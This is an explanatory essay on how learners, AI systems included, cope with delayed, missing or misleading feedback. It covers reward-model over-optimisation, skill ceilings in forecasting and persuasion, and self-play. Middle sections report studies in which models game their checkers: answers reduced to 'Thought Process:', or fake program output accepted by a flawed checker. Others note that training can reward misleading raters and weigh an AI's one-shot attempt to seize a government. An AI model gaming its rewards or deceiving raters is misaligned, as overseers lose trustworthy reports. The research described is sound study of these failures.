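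A learner needs more attempts to tell which of two choices is better when the task has a longer horizon. Suppose that each step adds an independent random amount to the final result, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a better choice at one particular step adds 0.5 on average. If that step is the whole task, the learner needs about 63 attempts with each choice to detect the difference. If the task has 100 such steps, the variance of the result is 100 times as large, and the learner needs about 6,300 attempts with each choice. RL updates become noisier with a longer horizon for the same reason. Each attempt also takes 100 times as many steps, so the total number of steps grows 10,000-fold. However, the learner can use the same attempts to study all 100 steps.

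Developers can reduce this noise by discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its value, and one that arrives after 1,000 steps counts for less than 0.01%. Discounting makes updates steadier, but a planner trained this way would give almost no weight to a disaster 1,000 steps ahead.

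Developers can also train a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player judges a position in the middle of a game. An action that raises the estimate gets credit immediately. This works well if the estimates are good, but if they are wrong in a consistent direction, the feedback is no longer delayed but is misleading.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested how much reward delay the algorithms of the time could tolerate. On several simulated tasks, performance fell substantially only once rewards arrived about 100 steps late. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, performance fell quickly even with shorter delays. These were physical tasks with frequent rewards, which makes them much easier than running a company.

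Delay also limits how many times a learner can act, see the result and change its approach. If results take two years, a learner gets ten such rounds in twenty years. A developer can run a million copies of an AI system at once, but none of them can use the first round's results before the third year begins. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that there is often only one instance of a real system, such as a particular factory, so a learner cannot run trials on it in parallel.

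Parallel copies can replace some rounds, but it takes many copies. Suppose a plan has ten stages with ten possible moves at each, only one of which works, and the result shows how many stages went right before the plan failed. A learner who can make ten attempts per round finds the right move for one stage each round, so at two years per round the whole plan takes twenty years. With a million copies, the learner can try every combination of moves for six stages at once and finish in two rounds, or four years. Finishing in one round would take ten billion copies. Each tenfold increase in copies lets the learner settle one more stage per round.

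If the learner only has to choose from a fixed list of options, one large round may be enough. Multiple rounds matter more when the results suggest what to try next, as in research and most contests with an opponent.

A learner can shorten the wait for feedback by using early signs of success, such as a fall in a patient's blood pressure, or by practising in a simulator. Historical records also help because the outcomes are already known, but they cover only what people chose to do.

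### Missing feedback

The personnel manager in Hogarth's example never sees how low scorers would have performed. Suppose the manager believes 30% of them would succeed in the job, when 70% would. If the company hires only applicants the manager thinks have a better than even chance of success, it hires no low scorers, so the manager never sees evidence against the belief.

The solution is deliberate exploration, sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. If the company hired 50 of the rejected applicants at random, about 35 would succeed, enough to show that the manager's estimate of 15 was wrong. Choosing at random matters because a manager who picked the 50 most impressive rejected applicants would learn little about the rest.

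A randomised trial applies the same idea to a choice between two methods. Each person receives only one method, so nobody sees how that person would have responded to the other. But with enough people, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference in their results shows the average effect of the choice.

Whether an AI developer can explore depends on how much harm a bad attempt would do. A chatbot can vary its wording at random across thousands of conversations with almost no harm. Exploration on machinery or patients can do harm, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that learners on real systems therefore have to stay close to familiar behaviour, which leaves most possible actions untested. Governments cannot randomly assign strategies to wars to compare how well they work.

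Language models explore to some extent in all RL training because they choose their words partly at random, but they can learn only from approaches they try. A model that would find the right approach to a problem once in a million attempts has about a one in 60,000 chance of finding it in 16 attempts. When all 16 fail, they receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others.

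In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, training cannot create an approach that starts with a probability of exactly zero. They conclude that this kind of training sharpens abilities a language model already has and cannot reliably extend them. That conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because a language model gives every sequence of words some probability, and practice on one problem can make a good approach to another more likely. But it does explain why developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve.

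### Misleading feedback

Suppose a system can answer questions with a plain method that is right 80% of the time or a persuasive method that is right 60% of the time. Raters who compare the two answers choose the persuasive one in 70% of cases because it sounds more certain. If the system starts by using each method equally often, it is right 70% of the time. Training it towards whatever raters prefer raises its ratings but eventually lowers its accuracy to 60%.

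Collecting more ratings makes this outcome more certain. After 11 comparisons, the plain method still has an 8% chance of being ahead by luck, which is the only thing that might lead the developer to the better method. After 101 comparisons, that chance is far below one in a thousand.

A small number of accurate checks would expose the problem. A developer would need to verify only about 80 answers from each method to detect a difference between 80% and 60% accuracy, by the same formula used for the canvasser. This is easy for questions with known answers but much harder for advice on a career or a military campaign, where the developer may have nothing better than the raters' opinions. In such cases, training can also reward a model for misleading its raters.

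Developers usually replace the raters with a reward model trained to predict their preferences, which adds another source of error. The model's score reflects both real quality and the model's mistakes, so a system that searches for very high scores will find answers on which the mistakes are unusually large and favourable. If the mistakes are mild, real quality may still improve, though more slowly than the score. If the system finds a bad answer that scores very well, quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws that relate the damage to the amount of optimisation.

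In a recent example, Plesner and colleagues trained a language model to write programs, using a second model as a judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. With a small judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the real test results peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65. With a larger judge, the real results reached 0.87 and stayed there, close to the 0.90 achieved with actual tests. They ran each version only once.

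Gupta and Joshi describe a cruder failure, in which some judges approve answers that contain only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought Process:". When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's answers became that phrase.

A checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to how much it will harm the model being trained. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the checker. With an accurate checker, one model reached about 86% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model levelled off at 64%. It began its answers with the word but mostly still did the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell below 1%, because the model learned to write text that looked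 like a computer program and then make up the program's output.

From these and similar tests, Egashira and colleagues concluded that the result depends on how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour goes with right answers. A harmful habit tends to die out if it is rare at the start, but can take over if it is common. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model stopped improving early. When the checker accepted errors on one side only, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because training pushed all its answers in one direction.

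Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Longer training did not reliably fix the faults that made a checker accept wrong answers, but occasional access to an accurate checker helped. Using one at every tenth step was enough for models whose performance would otherwise have levelled off, while models whose performance was heading for collapse needed one at every second step. A developer can provide an accurate checker for mathematics, but not for a five-year plan.

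### Reliable, noisy and adversarial raters

A rater who is always wrong is more useful than one who answers at random, provided that the learner knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, turned this into a training method. Their system learns a reward R for each piece of behaviour and, at the same time, a trust value α for each rater. It assumes that

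probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(α × [R(A) − R(B)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive α means that the rater tends to prefer the better behaviour. An α near zero means that the rater's choices are unrelated to quality, so the system ignores them. A negative α means that the rater tends to prefer the worse behaviour, so the system reverses the rater's choices.

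Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters on robot-control tasks. With two reliable raters and three who answered at random, a simulated walker performed poorly after 500 or 1,000 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000, as the noise averaged out. Replacing one random rater with an adversarial one, who consistently tended to prefer the worse behaviour, raised the walker's score after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533, because the system learned to do the opposite of what that rater preferred. A rater who was adversarial only half the time did not help.

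The formula predicts the same choices if the sign of every reward and every trust value is reversed. The ratings alone therefore cannot show whether the majority or the minority is right, however many comparisons are collected. The method treats the majority as correct. In simulations, it found the right answer about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and learned the opposite of the right answer when adversarial raters were clearly in the majority.

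This makes it less useful against human biases, because people tend to share them. If most raters prefer the persuasive answer to the accurate one, the system will rate them as reliable and may reverse the judgements of the few who check the facts. Similarly, averaging the opinions of Goldberg's 29 clinicians could not remove the mistakes they had in common. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that a dissenting rater may simply have different values, which would make reversing their choices unjustified.

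Different kinds of feedback may have different biases. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six kinds, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections. They suggest that one kind could correct the biases of another, but they tested only simulated feedback. The correction would also fail if both kinds had the same bias, for example if people who overrate confident answers also wrote overconfident demonstrations.

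### When the lesson expires

These fixes all take time, and the world may change before they are complete. The canvasser who needs 16 years to compare two methods will learn which one worked better on voters, on average, over those 16 years. Including older cases reduces noise, but those cases may describe conditions that no longer exist.

Suppose a method's success rate changes by one percentage point a year, and the canvasser estimates it by averaging her conversations from the last T years, at 5,000 a year. Her average squared error is then 0.25 ÷ (5,000 × T) from noise plus (0.01 × T ÷ 2)² from out-of-date cases. The total is smallest when T is one year, which leaves a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. Experience beyond the first year can't reduce this error if she uses a simple average.

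For a system with a million conversations a day, the best period is about nine days and the typical error is 0.02 points. It has 73,000 times as much data per year as the canvasser, but its estimate is only about 42 times as precise. If the world did not change, it would be 270 times as precise. Change therefore reduces the benefit of a large sample, but a system that collects data quickly still tracks a changing world much better than one that collects it slowly.

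This kind of speed does not help with delay. If results take two years and competitors change their behaviour every year, even unlimited trials will show how competitors used to behave. A learner's own success can also make what it learned outdated, as when a sales trick becomes so common that customers recognise it.

In RL, a checker that gives adequate feedback to a weak model may fail as the model gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker that had to judge solutions without an answer key. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

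## Whether unpredictable domains limit skill for every learner

Better feedback helps only until a learner has learned everything it can about an outcome from the available information. The remaining error is called irreducible error, and even the best possible predictor would make it. The skill ceiling is the best performance any learner could reach. In stock picking, this ceiling is very low for both human traders and machines with public data.

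Several writers think that ceilings of this kind will prevent AI systems from becoming superhuman persuaders or strategists. Their argument runs:

1. Some domains, including some that worry people most, have a high irreducible error.
2. Trained people already perform close to the limit in those domains.
3. Therefore no AI system can far surpass trained people there.

### Who makes the argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think computers overtook people by so much at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks require. They believe that in many other areas chance limits how well anyone can perform, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

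They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They set a high standard for AI by letting the human forecasters work in teams and use simple automated tools. They specify self-interest because many persuasion tests ask people to give up little or nothing. They admit that the predictions need some care to make precise, since it is unclear, for instance, how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

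In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where others can judge each piece of work on its own merits. They consider the long-term strategy needed to lead a company or a country different, because its results depend on many people who are hard to predict. Even the best forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches, until it is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, they argue, a plan with many branches of moves and counter-moves has little advantage over a simple one.

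Barak and Edelman ask whether an AI system carrying out long-term plans would have a large advantage over people who use AI for short-term work. They do not claim that such a system is impossible. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second company would have much of an advantage. Part of their evidence is that chief executives' cognitive test scores are above average but not exceptional.

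They also argue that long plans are hard to learn by RL. If each step carries a 5% risk of a dead end and the reward comes only after 100 steps, about 0.6% of attempts earn any reward. This argument is about how much training a task requires, and a task that requires an extremely large amount could still allow a high level of skill.

According to the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, tic-tac-toe has a very low skill ceiling, medicine and law have moderately high ones, and chess and mathematics have ceilings so high that a tiny group of people dominates everyone else. Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that persuasion and political talent have fairly low ceilings, because social life is noisy and people resist manipulation. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which may mean they suited the moment. Beyond a basic level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly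 by finding the right audience and making many attempts.

The politicians' records are weak evidence of a low ceiling on skill. Someone with a 70% chance of winning each of three elections wins all three about 34% of the time, and someone with a 50% chance does so about 13% of the time. With so few elections, even a large difference in talent is hard to tell from luck. Noise by itself also doesn't imply a low ceiling, as poker shows.

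### Irreducible error in numbers

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that all the available information puts an event at 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general,

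expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where p is the best probability given the information and q is the forecast. The first term is the irreducible error. Skill affects only the second, which is zero when the forecast equals p. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and one who says 50% has 0.25. So somebody can misjudge the chances by ten percentage points and still be within 0.01 of the best possible score.

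The floor of 0.21 holds only for a forecaster with this information. Suppose the event is an election victory, and a private poll would divide such elections into two equally common groups. The candidate wins 90% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who has seen the poll can say 90% for the first group and 50% for the second. The expected scores are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The poll therefore lowers the floor by 0.04, while the forecaster who said 60% could gain only 0.01 by using the old information perfectly.

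Enough information can reduce the minimum prediction error to zero. A prime minister who has already decided on a cabinet reshuffle can be certain of it, while a newspaper reader may only be able to guess. An AI system's ability to surpass people therefore depends partly on whether it can find out things they do not know. A persuader who has read ten years of someone's messages could predict that person's reactions more accurately than a stranger could. But some information does not exist yet, such as an undecided voter's final choice.

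Unlike pure forecasters, persuaders and planners can also change the outcome. Suppose a factory relies on one supplier with a 10% chance of failing. If it signs contracts with three such suppliers, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. The factory has become much safer without getting any better at predicting which supplier will fail. Barak and Edelman could reply that people already make simple plans like this.

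### Hurricanes and the two-week limit

Weather forecasting is a good case for checking claims about skill ceilings, because scientists have published estimates of its limits and later forecasts have tested them. It is also the field Barak and Edelman use as an analogy.

In 1990, the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts missed the centre of an Atlantic storm by about 300 nautical miles on average. By 2016, the error was about 100. But in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, Landsea and Cangialosi (2018) noted that progress had slowed or stopped between 2012 and 2016. They took another researcher's estimate that small errors in a storm's predicted track double about every 40 hours, and applied it to the error in 12-hour forecasts. The theoretical minimum errors they calculated were only slightly below forecasters' actual errors.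 They suggested that forecasters were near the limit of predictability or had already reached it.

They were cautious about this because five seasons are too few for a meaningful statistical test. They also reported that forecasters had beaten most of the limits estimated earlier, including one of about 120 nautical miles for three-day forecasts.

AI models have since improved on the official forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than all other publicly available models that season. It had also beaten the center's track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the model can give up to an extra day of warning. In October the model predicted from the start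 that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The official forecasters had used the model as one of their sources since 2025, so it outperformed them even though they could see its predictions.

These comparisons show that considerably better forecasts were still possible after expert forecasters had received excellent feedback and improved steadily for decades, and that the slowdown after 2012 was a poor guide to how much better. Because the comparisons are between forecasts of the same storms, they do not show whether the AI model has passed the limit that Landsea and Cangialosi calculated.

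The traditional limit on forecasting ordinary weather is about two weeks. It dates to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz popularized the idea as the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors in the starting data grow until they ruin the forecast.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting data slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. In a longer search on 61 of the starting times, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and practically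 useful skill for 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as weather agencies' typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. In the longer search, Vonich and Hakim used the actual weather up to day 32. They describe the result as a proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in real time.

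Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting data to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting data alone and made small changes to GraphCast. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit is not enough to tell whether the data or the model was at fault. They then accepted a change to the starting data only if it helped both models, and the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This suggests the remaining changes brought the starting data closer to the true state of the atmosphere, although Pangu-Weather was bound to benefit from changes selected partly because they helped it.

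The two-week limit may therefore depend partly on how well people can measure and model the atmosphere today. This is consistent with Barak and Edelman's general picture, since even the fitted forecasts were no better than ordinary ones after about 37 days, so skill still has a limit. But the hurricane record in particular gives little reason to expect that the best human forecasters have already reached it.

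### How close people are to the ceiling

Poor human performance in a domain does not show how much skill is possible there. For example, a simple formula outperformed Goldberg's clinicians. Even the best human performance so far may not show the limit.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a group of researchers who expect very fast AI progress. They accept that irreducible error exists but see no reason for it to begin at the human level. They suggest that people would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs identified by Philip Tetlock's research) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Better forecasters replaced each group. They add that evolution did not select people for their Brier scores, a measure of forecasting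 accuracy, so it would be a coincidence if human scores were the best possible.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that the current champions have reached the limit, but it is weaker evidence that much room for improvement remains, because a run of broken records can end. The men's 100 metres record fell many times in the twentieth century, but Usain Bolt's time from 2009 still stands. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may be one of the skills with less room to improve.

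One way to look for a limit on skill is to check whether very different methods reach about the same accuracy. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study by Reeves and several colleagues of predictions about American football, baseball and film revenues. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were only slightly more accurate than polls and very simple statistical models. Reeves concludes that most predictions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather, and expects AI forecasters to become at most slightly better than the best people in the next few years.

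Methods would also agree if they all lacked the same information. And sport may be a special case. Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, points out that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a sport with predictable results. Alexander calculates that prediction markets in the sports data scored about 0.04 Brier points better than always guessing 50%. On the forecasting website Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by about 0.13. People can therefore predict more about geopolitics than about sport, though the 0.13 figure measures only how much they have predicted so far.

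Alexander estimates by analogy how much room for improvement remains. The scale gives an average person a score of 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows the average probability each hypothetical AI system would assign to events that later happened, when a prediction market put them at 50%.

| If the best AI's lead over the best people resembled | Score | Probability |
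|---|---|---|
| the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of the best human team over earlier forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the lead of chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

The scores are rough, as Alexander acknowledges, and the analogies may not hold, but the table makes the disagreement more concrete. Both sides accept that AI could slightly surpass the best forecasters and that nobody can predict everything. They disagree about how much improvement is possible between those two points.

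Alexander and Reeves also disagree about what a ceiling in forecasting would imply for other skills. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander treats forecasting as a test case. If AI systems level off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. Reeves thinks this gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A machine that cannot beat people at Candy Land may still beat them at everything else. Reeves does accept persuasion as a meaningful test.

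Reeves seems right that each skill needs its own evidence. Forecasting at least has a common scale and thousands of questions with known answers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a limit on skill at persuading people to act against their own interests, but they do not measure it. It is hard to see how they could have, since no person has ever practised on millions of people and seen the results.

### Chaos, growth and long-term plans

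The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks Barak and Edelman misapply the idea of chaos. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, small errors grow until the starting data no longer help predict the outcome. The best forecast of the temperature in London on a day five years from now is therefore the usual temperature for that date. Wealth and technology, however, have kept growing over long periods instead of staying within fixed bounds. They must reach physical limits eventually, but humanity is still far from those limits. Kosoy concludes that AI has ample room to plan better than people over the long term.

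Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which may well keep growing but is best described by a fairly simple rule, and a chaotic part, which amounts to noise in the long run. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple ones eventually do better. Kosoy was not convinced, because slow and fast processes run at the same time and affect one another. A planner can start from the slow processes, decide where they should lead, and work backwards to what to do today.

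Barak's reply works better for forecasting than for action. Predicting that an economy will grow takes little skill, but a company can't learn from that prediction how to grow faster than its rivals. A company that grows by 3% a year is 4.4 times as large after fifty years, and one that grows by 5% is 11.5 times as large. The faster company may have grown by hiring better engineers and dropping bad projects sooner, without foreseeing any particular event.

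A plan can also be simple to state but hard to find, like the $0 offer that most of the business students missed in the experiment by Ball and colleagues.

Barak and Edelman can accept all this, since they expect AI to be very good at engineering and other short-term work. They answer that people will have the same help. Kosoy doubts that this will be enough, because even short-term goals can be hard to specify. A government may want its AI tools to secure a laboratory against every kind of attack without being able to define that precisely. The two sides still disagree about whether people with AI tools can keep up with AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals, and chaos theory does little to settle that question.

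### What a small edge is worth

Even if people are close to the ceiling, a system that gets slightly closer may gain a great deal. Take the event with a 70% chance again, and suppose most people believe the chance is 60%. If a ticket pays $1 when the event happens, they will sell it for about 60 cents. The ticket is worth 70 cents on average, so a buyer who knows the true chance makes an average profit of about 17%, even though the buyer's expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than the sellers'.

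Repetition makes a small edge more reliable. Suppose someone has a 52% chance of winning each of a series of even bets, and that the results are independent:

| Number of bets | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% |

On a roulette wheel with a single zero, the casino wins 51.4% of bets on red, and over many bets that small edge makes its profit almost certain.

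Large strategic choices are repeated far less often than roulette bets. A government may decide whether to go to war a few times in a generation, and a company may make only a handful of major acquisitions. Over 11 such choices, a decision-maker with a 52% chance of getting each one right has only a 55% chance of getting most of them right, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Choices also depend on one another. A company that makes 1,001 investments may be betting on only 11 questions, such as whether interest rates will fall. If each question decides 91 of the investments, which all succeed or fail together, the chance of winning most of them drops from 90% to 55%. A single loss may also end the series, as when a failed merger bankrupts the company, and the company then can't benefit from a good long-run average.

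The danger of a small edge therefore depends on how a system would use it. A system that sends a million fraudulent messages gets a million mostly separate attempts, so it can profit from being slightly more persuasive than a human fraudster. A system that tries to seize control of a government may get only one attempt, so it would need a much larger advantage to be confident of success.

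## Simulated practice and transfer from easier tasks

A system must already be skilled when it starts a task if it gets only one attempt, or if feedback comes too rarely or too late to learn from. It can gain that skill by practising in a simulation that copies the wicked environment but gives good feedback, or by learning other tasks that give good feedback and carrying the skill over, which researchers call transfer. People do both. Airline pilots rehearse engine fires in a simulator, and new prime ministers rely on what they learned in more junior posts.

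### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. In its simplest form, this works as follows:

1. The program starts by making more or less random moves.
2. It plays many games against a copy of itself.
3. The rules determine who won. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1.
4. The training program makes the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely.
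5. The improved program plays against copies of its new self, and the cycle repeats.

In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the games stay close and the results stay informative. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little from the results. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after about four hours of self-play on thousands of specialised chips.

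Self-play can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that the newest version beats the previous one but loses to an older one. Developers reduce this problem by keeping old versions as opponents, and sometimes by training extra programs just to find the main program's weaknesses.

The best poker programs used a related method that supplies feedback no human player gets. A person who folds never finds out what calling would have earned, but a simulator can work out the result of every option. Suppose a program always folds in a certain position and loses 10 chips, when calling would have won 20 on average and raising 50. Its "regret" is 30 for calling and 60 for raising. The program then picks each option in proportion to its regret, so next time it calls a third of the time and raises two-thirds of the time. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the program's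 average strategy approaches an equilibrium, where a player does not lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

### Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy

Between 2017 and 2022, programs that practised largely through self-play took on people at several games with hidden information, chance or long delays:

| Game | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poker, two players | Libratus (2017) | Beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands |
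| Poker, six players | Pluribus (2019) | Beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar (2019) | Ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five (2019) | Beat the reigning world champions 2–0, with a restricted choice of characters |
| Diplomacy | Cicero (2022) | Ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league |

The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus were superhuman in the strict sense at the forms of poker they played. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, and Pluribus by about 5. They reached this level despite hidden cards and luck because they could play as many practice hands as they needed.

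A hand of poker is short, however. In StarCraft, a war game, players see only part of the map and make thousands of moves, and an early decision about the economy can settle the match much later. AlphaStar reached the top rank of players but did not surpass the best professionals, and it learned from recordings of human games before starting self-play. Dota 2, a team battle game, is better evidence that superhuman play is possible in long games. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions in each. It became able to beat the champions after about 45,000 years of simulated play, which OpenAI ran in ten months. With that many games, even a crude method of credit assignment can work.

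The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics, because its seven players negotiate in private, make and break alliances, and then all move at once. An AI called Cicero played 40 games against people who did not know it wasn't human, and its average score was more than twice theirs. Most of them were not among the world's best players, so the result does not show that Cicero is superhuman.

An earlier experiment by the same research group at Meta showed a limit of self-play. The group trained a program called DORA on a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, using no human games. DORA was superhuman when only two players took part. With seven players, its style was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games, because it had picked up conventions that worked among copies of itself. Meta's later programs also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too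 far from how people play. In a 200-game tournament in 2022, again without negotiation, two of them scored higher on average than every human who played more than two games.

A program that plays an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't need to understand people, because nothing its opponent does can lower its expected score. That guarantee no longer holds when several players can cooperate. The best move then depends on what the others will actually do, so a program has to practise with partners who behave like people. Pluribus learned multiplayer poker without such partners, but poker gives players little opportunity to form alliances. Persuasion and political strategy depend on other people's reactions far more than poker does.

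### From the simulator to the world

A chess program practises in exactly the environment where it will play. In almost every other domain, the simulator only approximates the real environment, so a program may learn something that is true only of the simulator.

Engineers can sometimes get round this by varying the simulator. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, randomly changing the friction, the size of the cube and many other details so that the real hand would be just one more variation. The physical hand completed the puzzle 60% of the time from moderately difficult starting positions and 20% of the time from the hardest ones.

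People are harder to simulate than plastic cubes, because nobody has equations that accurately predict how a person will react to an argument. But an inaccurate simulator can still be useful. Suppose a company tests 1,000 sales pitches on simulated customers. The pitches' real effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the simulation adds a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The pitch with the best score will look about 7.2 points better than average. With real customers it will be about 1.4 points better, a fifth of the simulated gain. A perfect simulation would have identified a pitch about 3.2 points better than average.

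Consistent errors in a simulation do more damage than random ones. If simulated customers never get annoyed, a system that practises on them will learn to pester people, and more practice will make the habit worse.

Language models are an obvious choice for playing simulated people, but they can be too rational. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, point out that a lawyer who practised only against rational opponents might be unprepared for a real one. They therefore made language models follow equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people change their minds. One of these equations, by the economist David Grether, can be written as

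new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a belief. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence that is four times likelier if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives 50%. A judge who underreacts to evidence, with β at 0.5, reaches only 33%. One who neglects the initial odds, with α at 0.5, reaches 67%.

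Cheng and colleagues built their persuasion game from criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor tries to get a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court tries to reach the right verdict. Large language models could follow the game's equations when a prompt told them to. Small models struggled, but reinforcement learning reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings of the equations they had not practised.

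They then trained small models as persuaders. Models that practised against varied kinds of simulated judge shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only against judges that followed Bayes' rule. They kept this advantage against GPT-5-mini, which they had not practised against. As with the robot hand, varied practice seems to help a learner cope with something unfamiliar.

The persuaders' gains came from changing the beliefs of language models such as GPT-5-mini, though, and human volunteers only checked the labels on the evidence. The study therefore does not show that the training would make a system better at persuading people, or which equation best describes a given person. The game also leaves out much of real persuasion. The court eventually sees every piece of evidence, for example, so the prosecutor cannot win by hiding any of it.

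A developer with many users could improve simulated people by comparing their reactions with those of real users. The developer would still need to collect feedback from users, but much less than if all the practice were with real people.

### Learning on short tasks and working on long ones

If skills transferred from easier tasks to harder ones, developers would not need to simulate the world at all. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this case in a written exchange with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences. Ngo accepted that it is very difficult to train a system by trial and error on real tasks that take years to give feedback. But he argued that developers would more likely train systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and that the systems would then apply that reasoning to longer tasks. Similarly, people entering a new field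 can quickly learn and use sophisticated ideas after some instruction, without trying everything themselves.

Christiano agreed that this was the crucial point. He questioned whether there is really little reason to expect a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes to predict well over 1,000. He considered this an open empirical question, but thought that many plausible systems would keep working over longer periods, for example from 100 days to 10,000. A developer could also train a system to predict what its own judgement will be a minute later, linking many short predictions into a long one.

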